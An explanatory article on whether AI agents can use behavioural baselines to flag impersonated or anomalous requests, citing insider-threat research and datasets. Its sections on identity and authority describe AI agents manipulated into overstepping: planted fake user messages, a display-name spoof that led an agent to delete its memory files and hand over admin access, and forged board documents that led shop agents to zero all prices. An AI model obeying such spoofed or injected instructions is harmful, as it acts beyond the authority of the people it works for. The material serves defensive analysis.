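# Can AI Agents Learn What Is Normal in an Organization Well Enough to Flag Anomalous Requests?

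## What it means for an agent to know what is normal

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can look up records, send files, reset passwords and pay invoices. Companies connect agents to their internal systems and let employees, customers and suppliers make requests of them, often by email or chat, where the agent can't be sure who is writing. One proposed defence is a baseline, which is a model of what a person, a role or a whole organization usually does. An agent with a baseline could notice that a request doesn't fit and hold it until someone checks. Computer-security researchers have tried to catch intruders by their unusual behaviour since the 1980s, with mixed results, and a good deal of what they learned applies here.

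At a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, an accounts-payable agent pays the suppliers and handles 5,000 requests a day. Someone who appears to be a finance manager messages the agent that a supplier has changed banks, and asks it to enter the new account details before the next payment goes out. If the agent delays a genuine request, the supplier may be paid late, but if it complies with a fake one, it will send the supplier's payments to a thief until the supplier complains.

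This is a standard form of business email compromise (BEC), fraud by email in which the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain money or data. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put losses from BEC at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Bank details are the natural target. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who receives money. An agent that changes bank details on request has the wider discretion, even if its owners thought they had granted only the narrower authority.

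### What the agent can observe

The agent can see the sender's address and display name, and the message's channel, time and wording. It can also look up in company systems the manager's role and past requests, the supplier's payment history, and the written policy on changes of bank details. It cannot observe who is typing, and it cannot tell from the message whether the supplier really rang the manager that morning, whether someone stole the manager's password last week, or what the sender wants.

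The evidence that automatically comes with a message is also the easiest to fake. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that checked an account's user ID and caught someone posing as its owner. In a new channel, the agent accepted the same impersonation based on a display name and tone of voice.

Examining the message more closely doesn't help much either, as Zhao and Lin (2026) show in *DEPUTYBENCH*. They wrote 100 tasks and set each one in two versions of a simulated company. The request, tools and policies are the same in both versions, but one record differs, such as whether a new payment recipient has passed verification. That record makes the request authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other, and the agent has to find it. To pass a task, the agent must finish the work where the request is authorized and do no harm where it isn't. The best of 11 model configurations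 did this 59.8% of the time.

### Who might have sent it

Four kinds of sender could be behind the message to the accounts-payable agent, and they leave very different traces.

*An outsider with a lookalike address* writes from a domain that differs from the company's by a letter or two. The agent can catch this sender by comparing the address with the staff directory, without knowing the manager's habits.

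*An outsider in a compromised account* passes that comparison because the account is genuine. The address is right, the login worked, and the mailbox may hold years of the manager's correspondence to copy from. A baseline is most useful in this case because it can still expose unusual behaviour, such as an odd hour, a new device, a supplier this manager has never dealt with, or a skipped step in the usual procedure.

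*An insider misusing real authority* would be the actual finance manager redirecting the supplier's payments to a personal account. Security specialists call this an insider threat, meaning harm done by someone with legitimate access, through malice or carelessness. The manager's identity and role are both real. Worse, the baseline consists of the manager's own habits, which may already include earlier thefts.

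*An honest employee with an unusual need* can look worse than any of them. Suppose the supplier did change banks, and the manager is covering for a sick colleague and writing from an airport. Almost every signal looks suspicious, but the right response is to make the change. Honesty isn't always enough to justify a request, however, because, as Zhao and Lin point out, an honest employee may ask for something the rules currently forbid.

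Impersonation means making a request while posing as someone else. It includes requests sent from a lookalike address or a compromised account, but not those a dishonest manager makes in their own name. This exclusion matters later for counting successes.

### Unusual and harmful are different properties

An anomaly is an event that is improbable given the baseline, whether or not it does harm. Some anomalies are harmful and some are harmless, and the same is true of normal events. The invented company could see all four combinations in a single month.

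| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Improbable under the baseline** | An impostor writes at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar device, asking for new bank details and payment the same day | The real manager asks for new details for twelve suppliers at once, because the bank they all used has closed |
| **Ordinary under the baseline** | An intruder in the manager's account waits for month-end, when such changes are common, and replies inside an existing thread with the supplier | The manager approves the same cleaning invoice as every month |

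A baseline sorts requests into the rows. The company wants them sorted into the columns.

*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) argued that security researchers had for years started from the assumption that attacks are anomalous, then built systems on the reverse assumption, that anomalous activity is an attack. Gates and Taylor objected that many normal-looking events are malicious and many odd-looking ones are not. They declined to define "malicious" in general terms because the definition depends on local policy. A military network may treat any peer-to-peer file sharing as hostile, while a university may consider it acceptable. Likewise, a manager's email changing bank details is routine at a company that allows such changes by email and a violation at one that forbids them.

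*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which evaluates software for finding unapproved AI agents on employees' computers, includes an extreme case. In its "behavioural twin" test, an agent and an ordinary program run the same script with the same command shell and pattern of connections, and differ only in the remote service they contact. Rules based on behaviour alone have to flag both or neither. According to the paper, authorization is a property of identity and policy, so more detail about behaviour won't show whether a program is authorized.

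A baseline estimates how often the real manager would send a message like this one. The chance that the sender is an impostor also depends on how often an impostor would send such a message and on how common impostors are. For example, a baseline would score a manager's first request to freeze all payments to a supplier as highly unusual, even though a thief would gain very little from the freeze and so has little reason to request it.

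### From Denning's model to commercial products

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the founding version of the approach in 1987. Her intrusion-detection model built statistical profiles of expected behaviour from a computer's audit records, which log what users and programs did, and flagged departures from a profile as possible break-ins. Gates and Taylor quote its premise that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage".

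The rival approach, misuse or signature detection, starts from a stock of known attacks. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, explains that misuse-based methods model malicious behaviour and compute how closely a new event resembles it, whereas anomaly-based methods model legitimate behaviour and compute how far a new event is from it. For the accounts-payable agent, a signature might be "new bank details, plus urgency, plus a sender's domain registered last week". Checking for it takes little computation, and the result is easy to explain to the person whose request is stopped. But a signature only works for tricks that someone has already encountered. A baseline can in principle catch new ones, though it also flags legitimate requests of a kind nobody has seen before.

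Gates and Taylor describe four types of departure from normal that count as anomalies. Three come from earlier work by Maxion and Tan: an item that has never appeared before, a sequence that has never appeared before, and a sequence that has appeared, but less often than a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the time. Gates and Taylor add a fourth, a measured quantity that differs from its baseline by more than a limit the user sets, such as two standard deviations.

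The first type is nearly useless for bank details. Genuine changes and thefts both involve an account number the company has never seen, so a detector that flagged new numbers would flag every change of bank details. A one-line rule can do that without a baseline. To help, a baseline has to cover the circumstances of the request, such as whether this manager normally deals with this supplier, and whether a change of details normally follows a letter or a ticket from the supplier and there is one this time.

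More broadly, Gates and Taylor also doubted that Denning's premise, which she developed with a single computer in mind, applied to networks, where legitimate traffic varies so much that it has no stable normal. It's not obvious whether requests to an agent are more like activity on a single computer or traffic on a network. Payment requests are probably more regular than internet traffic, since invoices, purchase orders and approval rules constrain them. Still, a baseline goes out of date as suppliers change and people change jobs, a problem known as drift.

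Denning's approach is now sold as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), security software that builds baselines for people and machines and scores departures from them. Splunk, which sells one such product, says the software extracts features such as login frequency or the volume of data accessed, builds a baseline for each user or machine, measures deviations from it, and assigns a risk score. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how likely a given user is to perform a given activity, with the most abnormal activities scoring highest. Microsoft draws each baseline from the user's own history, the organization as a whole, and a peer group of people with similar roles, whose pooled behaviour supplements the user's history when it is limited. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* also lists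 comparisons over time and across locations and devices.

So the score measures improbability, and a human analyst is supposed to work out whether the improbable thing was also harmful. An agent about to change a bank record has no analyst standing by unless the company provides one. The raw material differs as well. Splunk names authentication logs, endpoints (laptops, phones and the like) and network traffic as sources, and typical findings for Microsoft are an anomalous sign-in or an anomalous change of privileges. At the invented company, software of this kind might well notice that the finance manager's account had signed in from a strange place an hour before the message. It would have much less to go on in judging whether this manager has any business with this supplier, and that second judgement is the one the agent needs. (Companies also have the mirror-image problem of saying what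 is normal for the agents themselves, as Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reports.)

### Measuring whether a baseline helps

Four quantities describe how well such a defence works. The accounts-payable agent handles 100,000 requests over 20 working days. Suppose five of them come from impostors.

- The *base rate* is the share of all requests that are in fact impersonations, here five in 100,000.
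- *Recall* is the share of impersonations that the defence flags. If it flags four of the five, recall is 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. At 1%, the agent holds up about 50 legitimate requests every day.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are in fact impersonations. It tells the person who reviews the flags how often the effort pays off, and a low base rate drags it down even when the other figures look good.

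This scheme counts a flag on the dishonest finance manager's request as a false positive, because the request involves no impersonation. The flag lowers precision and adds nothing to recall, even though the company would want it.

An agent can get high recall by refusing every request, which catches every impostor but also rejects every legitimate request. On Zhao and Lin's deliberately hard tasks, the two configurations of OpenAI's GPT 6.2 explicitly refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

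Gates and Taylor criticized earlier research for treating false-positive rates above 1% as acceptable. One detector they reviewed caught 99% of attacks with a 4% false-alarm rate on a day of training data, and 99.9% with a 14% rate on separate test data. They could not determine the unit behind these percentages, which might have been a packet of data or a whole session. If the unit were a single request, a 4% rate at the invented company would hold up about 200 legitimate requests each day. Checking them at ten minutes each would be full-time work for four people.

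The harm from a false alarm also depends on who receives it. *Detecting Shadow AI* observes that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but one sent to the user interrupts a person who did nothing wrong, and a detector that does this constantly loses its users' trust within a day. Employees who stop trusting the agent's questions will click through them or find a way to pay suppliers without the agent.

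The question about baselines is whether giving the agent one raises its recall on impersonation above what it achieves without one, at a false-positive rate people will tolerate. The comparison is necessary because a directory lookup already exposes lookalike addresses, so a baseline that caught only those senders would add interruptions without improving recall.

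## Checking identity and authority before judging normality

Company records can settle whether the account behind any request is the one it claims to be and whether it may make that request. For example, a directory lookup catches a lookalike address because the address isn't in the directory. An agent therefore has no good reason to estimate these things from behaviour, which would hold up some honest people and let some impostors through.

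An incident at Meta, which owns Instagram, shows what can happen when the lookup is missing. Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts could send a password-reset link to an email address the person supplied. The system did not properly verify that the address belonged to the account, so strangers received reset links for accounts they didn't own, as Meta admitted in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Meta blamed a bug in separate code and said the tool itself had worked as intended. Its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, six weeks before Meta discovered it.

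A baseline would have been a poor substitute for that lookup. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by the hackers, in which the attacker appears to connect from the account owner's usual home town or nearby. UEBA products compare location, among other things, and this location would have looked normal. Comparing two email addresses would have stopped the attack regardless of where it came from.

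### Names, identifiers and signatures

An account holder can usually change their display name, but the identifier the platform assigns to the account stays the same. *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, describes an owner-spoofing case that exploited this difference. A researcher on the chat service Discord kept asking an agent called Ash for other people's information. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash detected that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash complied with requests to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change its name, and reassign administrative access.

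Ash couldn't see the first conversation from the new channel, so it lost the ID it had noticed and the suspicions it had formed. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing Chris's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so it seems Ash had no permanent record of that ID. The researcher's ID was presumably still visible, but Ash had nothing to compare it with. This is one episode with one agent, so we can't infer from it how often agents fail this way.

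The suggested fix works on Discord, but an agent that also takes requests by email and phone needs a verified identifier for each channel. A company can keep those identifiers in its staff directory and have ordinary software check the sender against them before the message reaches the model, so the check doesn't depend on what the model remembers.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, arrived at a similar defence by trial and error. In their simulation, one agent (the defender) holds private information about a person (the data subject), and another (the attacker) tries to extract it. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions to find ones that worked, then rewrote the defender's to resist them, and the cycle repeated. The score, leak velocity, is 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action, lower if it leaks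 later, and zero if nothing leaks.

| Attacker's approach | Defender's approach | Average leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Follows general privacy instructions | 3.4% |
| Claims consent and urgency | Follows general privacy instructions | 76.0% |
| Claims consent and urgency | Requires explicit confirmation from the data subject | 2.5% |
| Poses as the data subject and sends the confirmation | Requires explicit confirmation from the data subject | 42.2% |
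| Poses as the data subject and sends the confirmation | Checks the sender at each step and contacts the data subject if necessary | 7.1% |

The forged confirmations came from the attacker's own email account. Zhang and Yang think this would never fool a person, and it wouldn't fool a program that compares addresses either. Contacting the data subject goes further than comparing addresses, because it is a form of out-of-band verification, where a request is confirmed through a separate channel that the requester did not supply.

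The defence consisted entirely of written instructions, so it depended on how well the model followed them. It stopped the leaks completely with GPT-4.1 as the defender, but with three weaker models it did about as well as the previous defence or slightly worse. In a small trial with a real Outlook mailbox, an agent running on GPT-5.1 accepted an obviously spoofed consent message in three of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests the problem isn't confined to the simulation.

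A digital signature is a stronger check than an address. The sender's software computes it from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's software uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly requires that when agents pass work to one another, the authority at every step be "cryptographically traceable to a human grant". Neither of these checks identifies the person at the keyboard, so a thief who controls the finance manager's laptop may be able to sign messages as the manager.

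### Mistaking a document for the user

Checking the sender does little good if the model then follows instructions in somebody else's text. The accounts-payable agent reads emails and invoices from outsiders, and any of these may contain role spoofing, which is text made to look like a message from the user.

A language model receives everything as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers separate the messages, and a label after each marker gives the source, such as the user or a software tool. Outside text can't contain the genuine markers, so a model could in principle always identify the source of each message. But *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman, et al., 2026) found that models also rely on cues that an attacker can fake. A model can mistake a short instruction for a user's message because it reads like one,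 or mistake similar-looking formatting for the real markers.

To measure how much this matters, they gave agents everyday tasks involving things like bank accounts, calendars and email, and planted a fake user message in the data that a tool returned. The fake message contained another task from the same set, so the agent had no reason to refuse it as harmful. Every model tested carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%.

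They also used AgentDojo, an existing set of tests that includes plainly malicious tasks. For each model, they divided the rate at which it obeyed a planted instruction by the rate at which it obeyed the same instruction from the real user. The ratio ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore about as likely to obey a planted instruction as one from the user, though it carried out under a third of these tasks in either case.

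The tests let the attacker insert any text, whereas a real system might filter some of it out. Training doesn't seem to be a complete defense, though. When Edelman and colleagues trained a model to resist fakes based on style, it remained vulnerable to fakes based on formatting. They had more success with probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity and flag when the model is treating a tool's output as the user's words. Probes need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks. Such a company can still ensure that the agent's permissions never depend on the model's judgment of who is asking.

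### Whose permission the agent is using

Even if the message does come from the finance manager's account, the manager may not have the authority to change bank details, while the agent needs that authority to do its job. A program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's permission covered that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and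 its own licence, and could not keep the two separate. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token the user had given it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee with a genuine login who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to query the HR database but the employee isn't, so security fails if the agent runs the query. If the agent acts with the employee's permissions instead, the database refuses the query, and nobody has to judge whether the request was typical of that employee.

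Checking authority gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent only to summarize invoices, but a message in the inbox contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the finance agent's credentials are valid, so the payment goes through. The payment system can confirm which program called it, but can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Language models are unlikely to catch this because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, developers don't generally train them to check the authority of whoever is prompting them.

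*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are common software for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorized. An agent with a tool for changing payout accounts can therefore enter any account number. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a change to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list of verified ones. When given a simulated business email compromise message, two cheaper models each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

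The list has to come from outside the model, because otherwise anyone who fooled the model could add to it. A new account is never on the list, so ScopeGate would block the supplier's honest change of bank details as well as the theft until someone had verified the new account and added it. This makes payments much safer, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the manager's message.

### Claimed roles and forged documents

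In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small office shop. People messaged it on Slack, and some fooled it with unsupported claims about who had decided what. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote to name Claudius's manager, a second agent acting as CEO. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed the claim, then confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. The project's overseers had to take back control.

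Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom run its own trial, starting in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima republished. One journalist invented a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. After a week the newsroom got a second version, with a newer model and the CEO agent to oversee it. Another journalist gave this version a forged certificate of incorporation and fake minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the CEO agent's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and all prices went back to zero.

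Stern reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs said that the long conversation may have crowded out Claudius's instructions, and that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic also says it had added no new defences against such tricks, so the trial is weak evidence about how a well-protected agent would behave. In its own offices, Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

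The two journalists invented a rule and a board decision. They didn't need to pose as colleagues, so a check of user IDs would have passed both of them. A list of who may change prices would have stopped them, provided nobody in the chat could edit it. A baseline might have flagged the first demand for free goods, but one trained on that first week would have rated the second demand as less unusual.

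### What passes every check

A thief using the finance manager's account has the right user ID and all of the manager's permissions, and so does a dishonest manager. In both cases, the agent can check the requests only against the manager's past behaviour.

Impostors who are hired under false names are even harder to catch. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) cites a US Justice Department case from April 2026, in which two US residents were sentenced for placing fraudulent workers at more than 100 American companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of more than 80 people and earned over $5 million for the North Korean government. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement whether any company's security software raised an alert.

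A baseline might not have caught an impostor hired under a stolen identity. The employer issues the worker a genuine account, and the worker's history starts on the first day of the job, so the baseline is built from the impostor's own behaviour. It would flag almost none of the worker's requests, even though every one is an impersonation. Comparison with a peer group helps only if the impostor does the job differently from colleagues. PYMNTS argues that the immediate danger at a bank is that such a worker uses approved access to read customer records and fraud-detection models, then studies them for months before anything visible happens.

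## Building a baseline of how people and roles behave

Before an agent can compare the finance manager's request with the manager's past behaviour, the company has to turn its logs into a description of that behaviour. A log is a long list of small events, such as a login at 8:52 and a file opened at 8:54, and few of them mean much alone. Turning them into a baseline takes five steps.

1. *Choose the events.* The accounts-payable agent's own record of requests is the obvious place to start, and logins and file access may add context.
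2. *Group them*, usually by person and day, or by session, which runs from login to logout.
3. *Compute features*, which are numbers that summarize each group, such as how many suppliers the manager dealt with that day.
4. *Fit a model of normal* to the features from past days. It can be anything from an average to a neural network.
5. *Score departures* by how improbable the model makes each new day or session.

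In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) computed over 100 features from records of office workers' computer use. Some were counts, such as attachments sent or print jobs submitted, and others were ratios, such as the share of file activity that involved removable drives. A count of 40 print jobs means little without a comparison, and they tried several. Comparing a person's activity on one day with their activity on other days shows which days are unusual for that person. Comparing it with everyone else's activity on the same day cancels out company-wide swings, such as a month-end rush. Comparing it with a peer group's activity shows who behaves differently from their colleagues.

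Grouping by day suits an analyst who reviews yesterday's activity, but an agent needs a score for each individual request before it acts. The day's totals aren't complete until evening, and by then the agent would already have changed the supplier's bank details.

### A surprise score for one request

One such score is surprise, measured in bits:

surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the estimated probability that this person's next request would be of this kind. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit.

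The hard part is estimating p for someone who has never made such a request. Going by personal history alone, p would be zero and the surprise infinite, so the agent would stop everybody's first change of bank details. Blending in the peer group avoids this:

p = λ · p(person) + (1 − λ) · p(peer group), where λ = n / (n + k)

In this formula, p(person) is the share of the person's past requests that were of this kind, p(peer group) is the same share among the person's peers, and n is the number of requests the person has made. The designer chooses k, the number of requests at which the person's own history counts as much as the peer group's.

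Suppose k is 50, and three employees each ask to change a supplier's bank details for the first time. Accounts clerks make this request 2% of the time and engineers 0.01% of the time.

| Employee | Past requests | λ | Peer rate | p | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced clerk | 200 | 0.8 | 2% | 0.004 | 8.0 bits |
| New clerk | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| Experienced engineer | 200 | 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |

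For the experienced clerk, the sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or one request in 250. The engineer has the same personal history, 200 requests with no changes of bank details, so the 7.6-bit gap between them comes entirely from their job titles.

### New staff and wrong job titles

The new clerk gets the lowest score of the three. This is partly reasonable, because 200 requests without a change of bank details suggest that such changes aren't part of the experienced clerk's job, while nobody knows yet what the new clerk's job will involve. But a thief with a choice of accounts would do best to pick the new clerk's. The protection improves slowly. After 50 requests with no change of bank details, the new clerk's first request for such a change would score 6.6 bits, one bit more than on the first day.

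Raising the score for all new staff would hinder the thief, but it would also delay new clerks' ordinary work. A company could instead require a second approval for bank changes during someone's first few weeks, which doesn't depend on predicting what the new clerk will do.

The score depends on accurate role data. If the staff directory wrongly lists the new clerk as an engineer, the same request scores 13.3 bits instead of 5.6. The opposite error is more dangerous. Listing the engineer as a clerk cuts the engineer's score from 15.6 bits to 8.0, so anyone who can edit job titles can make a suspicious request look much more ordinary. Companies therefore need to guard role records about as carefully as permissions.

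Job titles make crude peer groups, since two clerks with the same title may deal with different suppliers. Senator and colleagues also used software that finds groups in the records, based on who communicates with whom and who shares resources such as printers. This reveals working relationships that the directory doesn't show, but the groups may be harder to explain to an employee whose request the agent has stopped.

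A real score would need at least two additions. The first is a small minimum for p, set by the designer, because p is still zero if neither the person nor any peer has ever made a certain kind of request. The second is information besides the kind of request, such as the time it arrives. If the experienced clerk's message arrives at an hour that accounts for only one in 64 of the clerk's messages, that adds 6 bits, for a total of 14.0.

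Adding the bits is correct only if the two facts are independent, and often they aren't. A manager at an airport may write at an odd hour, from a new device and on an unfamiliar network, and adding the bits would count one trip three times. Senator and colleagues tried a method that assumes independence and another that learns which features go together. The second method generally performed better. It created fake records by picking each feature's value independently, then trained a classifier to tell the real records from the fakes.

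### Masqueraders at the command line

Researchers were combining personal and pooled histories long before companies had AI agents. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested six methods for detecting masqueraders, their word for people using compromised accounts. One method shifted its estimate of each person's habits towards the average for all users.

They recorded the first 15,000 commands run by each of about 70 Unix users, then picked 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as masqueraders. Each victim's record had 150 blocks of 100 commands. The first 50 blocks were genuine and served as training data. In each later block there was a 1% chance that a masquerader's commands would start to appear, and once they had, an 80% chance that they would continue into the next block. This produced 40 intrusions, and the analysts didn't know how many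 there were or where they were.

| Method | What raises the alarm | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user and rare among others | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unlikely pairs of consecutive commands | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unlikely longer sequences | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Compression | New commands that compress poorly alongside old ones | 5.0% | 34.2% |
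| Sequence-Match | Little overlap with past ten-command sequences | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| IPAM | Commands that past behaviour fails to predict | 2.7% | 41.1% |

Schonlau and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% with the first four methods, but all four exceeded it. When they later adjusted the thresholds to compare the methods fairly, the best methods missed about 70% of masquerader blocks at a 1% false-positive rate and about 30% at 5%.

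Whether a baseline catches an intruder can depend on what it measures. In the account of a victim labeled user 9, a masquerader repeated the same three commands in the same order for several hundred commands. User 9 had used all three before, so a method that looked for unfamiliar commands missed the intrusion. The methods that tracked order detected it because user 9 had never run the commands in that order. A thief using the finance manager's account could likewise be caught by taking familiar steps in an unusual order.

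The experiment was hard by design. The masqueraders were ordinary users doing their own work, so they didn't search for passwords or copy secret files as a real intruder might. For privacy reasons, the log recorded only command names, so it might show that someone had copied a file but not which file. But the test was easier than an agent's task in that the methods could use many commands, while the accounts-payable agent may have to decide after one message. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions after one block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, which is a thousand commands.

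### Invented thefts in a real company's records

In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a $35 million programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) to find insider threats in much larger datasets. Senator and colleagues built one of its systems, PRODIGAL, and tested it on records from a real company they could not name. Monitoring software on about 5,500 people's computers logged some 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing.

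The company had few known thefts to detect, so a separate team of experts invented some, modelled on real cases, and added them to the records of real employees. In the main scenario, three insiders conspired over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. Malicious activity made up about 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). Senator and colleagues learned what the scenarios were only after submitting their results.

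Their headline result was an AUC of 0.979 for October 2012. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious user-day ranks above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But the 50 top-ranked user-days from that run included only 2 of the 44 malicious ones. Both figures can be true because there are so many legitimate days. In a month with 100,000 of them, a malicious day that outranks 97.9% still has about 2,100 legitimate days above it.

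The results for September, when there were 98 malicious user-days to find, show how misleading AUC can be:

| Detector | AUC | Found in top 50 | Found in top 500 | Found in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector, each day compared with the person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Same detector, each day compared with everyone's activity that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Detector for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

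The detector with the worst AUC was by far the most useful to anyone with time to check only 500 cases. It was also the closest to a signature, because Senator and colleagues had designed it to find a particular kind of theft. They did not yet know what malicious activity the experts had inserted, but their guess was nearly right. Their detector for fraudsters, which looked for a different scenario, ranked none of the 98 malicious user-days in its top 500.

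In a follow-up study, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues tested an ensemble, which combines the scores of many detectors, on eight months of real activity containing scenarios that the developers had not anticipated. They report that it could detect a large variety of them. In a 16-month test, an ensemble came within 5% of the best individual detectors. That is encouraging because a company can't know in advance which detector will be best.

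The PRODIGAL results also show that simplifying a baseline can make detection worse. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 features that varied least from day to day, the AUC of their general detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793, because those features had mattered in combination with others. A person picking a few obviously suspicious signs would probably have left them out.

### The synthetic company

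ADAMS also produced the dataset that most later researchers have used. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Glasser and Lindauer generated artificial employee records, because real ones raise legal and privacy problems. The dataset is called CERT, after the computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University that released it. Its logs cover logins, file transfers, web use, email and removable drives at an imaginary organization over about 500 days.

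The generator gives each imaginary employee relationships, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, which all affect one another. In one scenario, there are layoffs in an employee's group, and the laid-off colleagues' records stop. The remaining employee becomes less satisfied and less punctual, and eventually uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

Every link in that chain is an assumption. Glasser and Lindauer admit that some of their models of behaviour were plausible theories they hadn't validated. They say a researcher can use the data to confirm that software finds the employees who use USB drives most, but not to learn whether those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the answer depends on what the data's makers put in. For the same reason, a company can't use it to learn whether an unusual change of bank details is likely to be theft.

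The releases also differ greatly in difficulty. In release 4.2, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious (7%), while in release 6.2 only five of the 4,000 are (about 0.1%). Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that trained detectors on CERT data and found that nearly half used release 4.2 and under a quarter used 6.2. They conclude that this preference has inflated the field's results. They also found that the choice of features affected performance more than model complexity did, so a company is probably better off improving its features than buying a more complex model.

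### Why recent scores flatter the methods

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors with high F1 scores on CERT would score as well in a more realistic simulation. They had language-model agents play the 20 employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution for a month. The agents held meetings, wrote emails and planned their days, and some carried out attacks alongside their normal duties.

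Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that four existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the new data. Their detailed results average about 0.93 and 0.76, a similar drop from a lower start. Five security experts who rated samples of the logs for realism gave CERT 1.78 out of 5 and the new data 4.20. CERT's low rating is easy to understand, because Glasser and Lindauer drew the text of its emails from Wikipedia articles, and the sample that Yu and colleagues print is about a ballet. A detector trained on such data can learn when people send email, but very little about what they normally ask for.

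Training on CERT and testing on the new companies gave far worse results. Three of the four detectors flagged every item. They still scored an F1 of 0.46, because attacks made up 30% of the test items. If attacks had been as rare as they were in PRODIGAL's data, flagging everything would have scored 0.0016. The CERT tests also seem to have had an unrealistically high share of attacks. Yu and colleagues used release 6.2, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent with each other only if about a third or more of the test items were attacks.

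In the new companies, agents running on the DeepSeek model often worked late into the night because they got stuck in loops of revising documents. Their working day ended at 22:47 on average. A baseline fitted to their logs would treat this as normal office behaviour.

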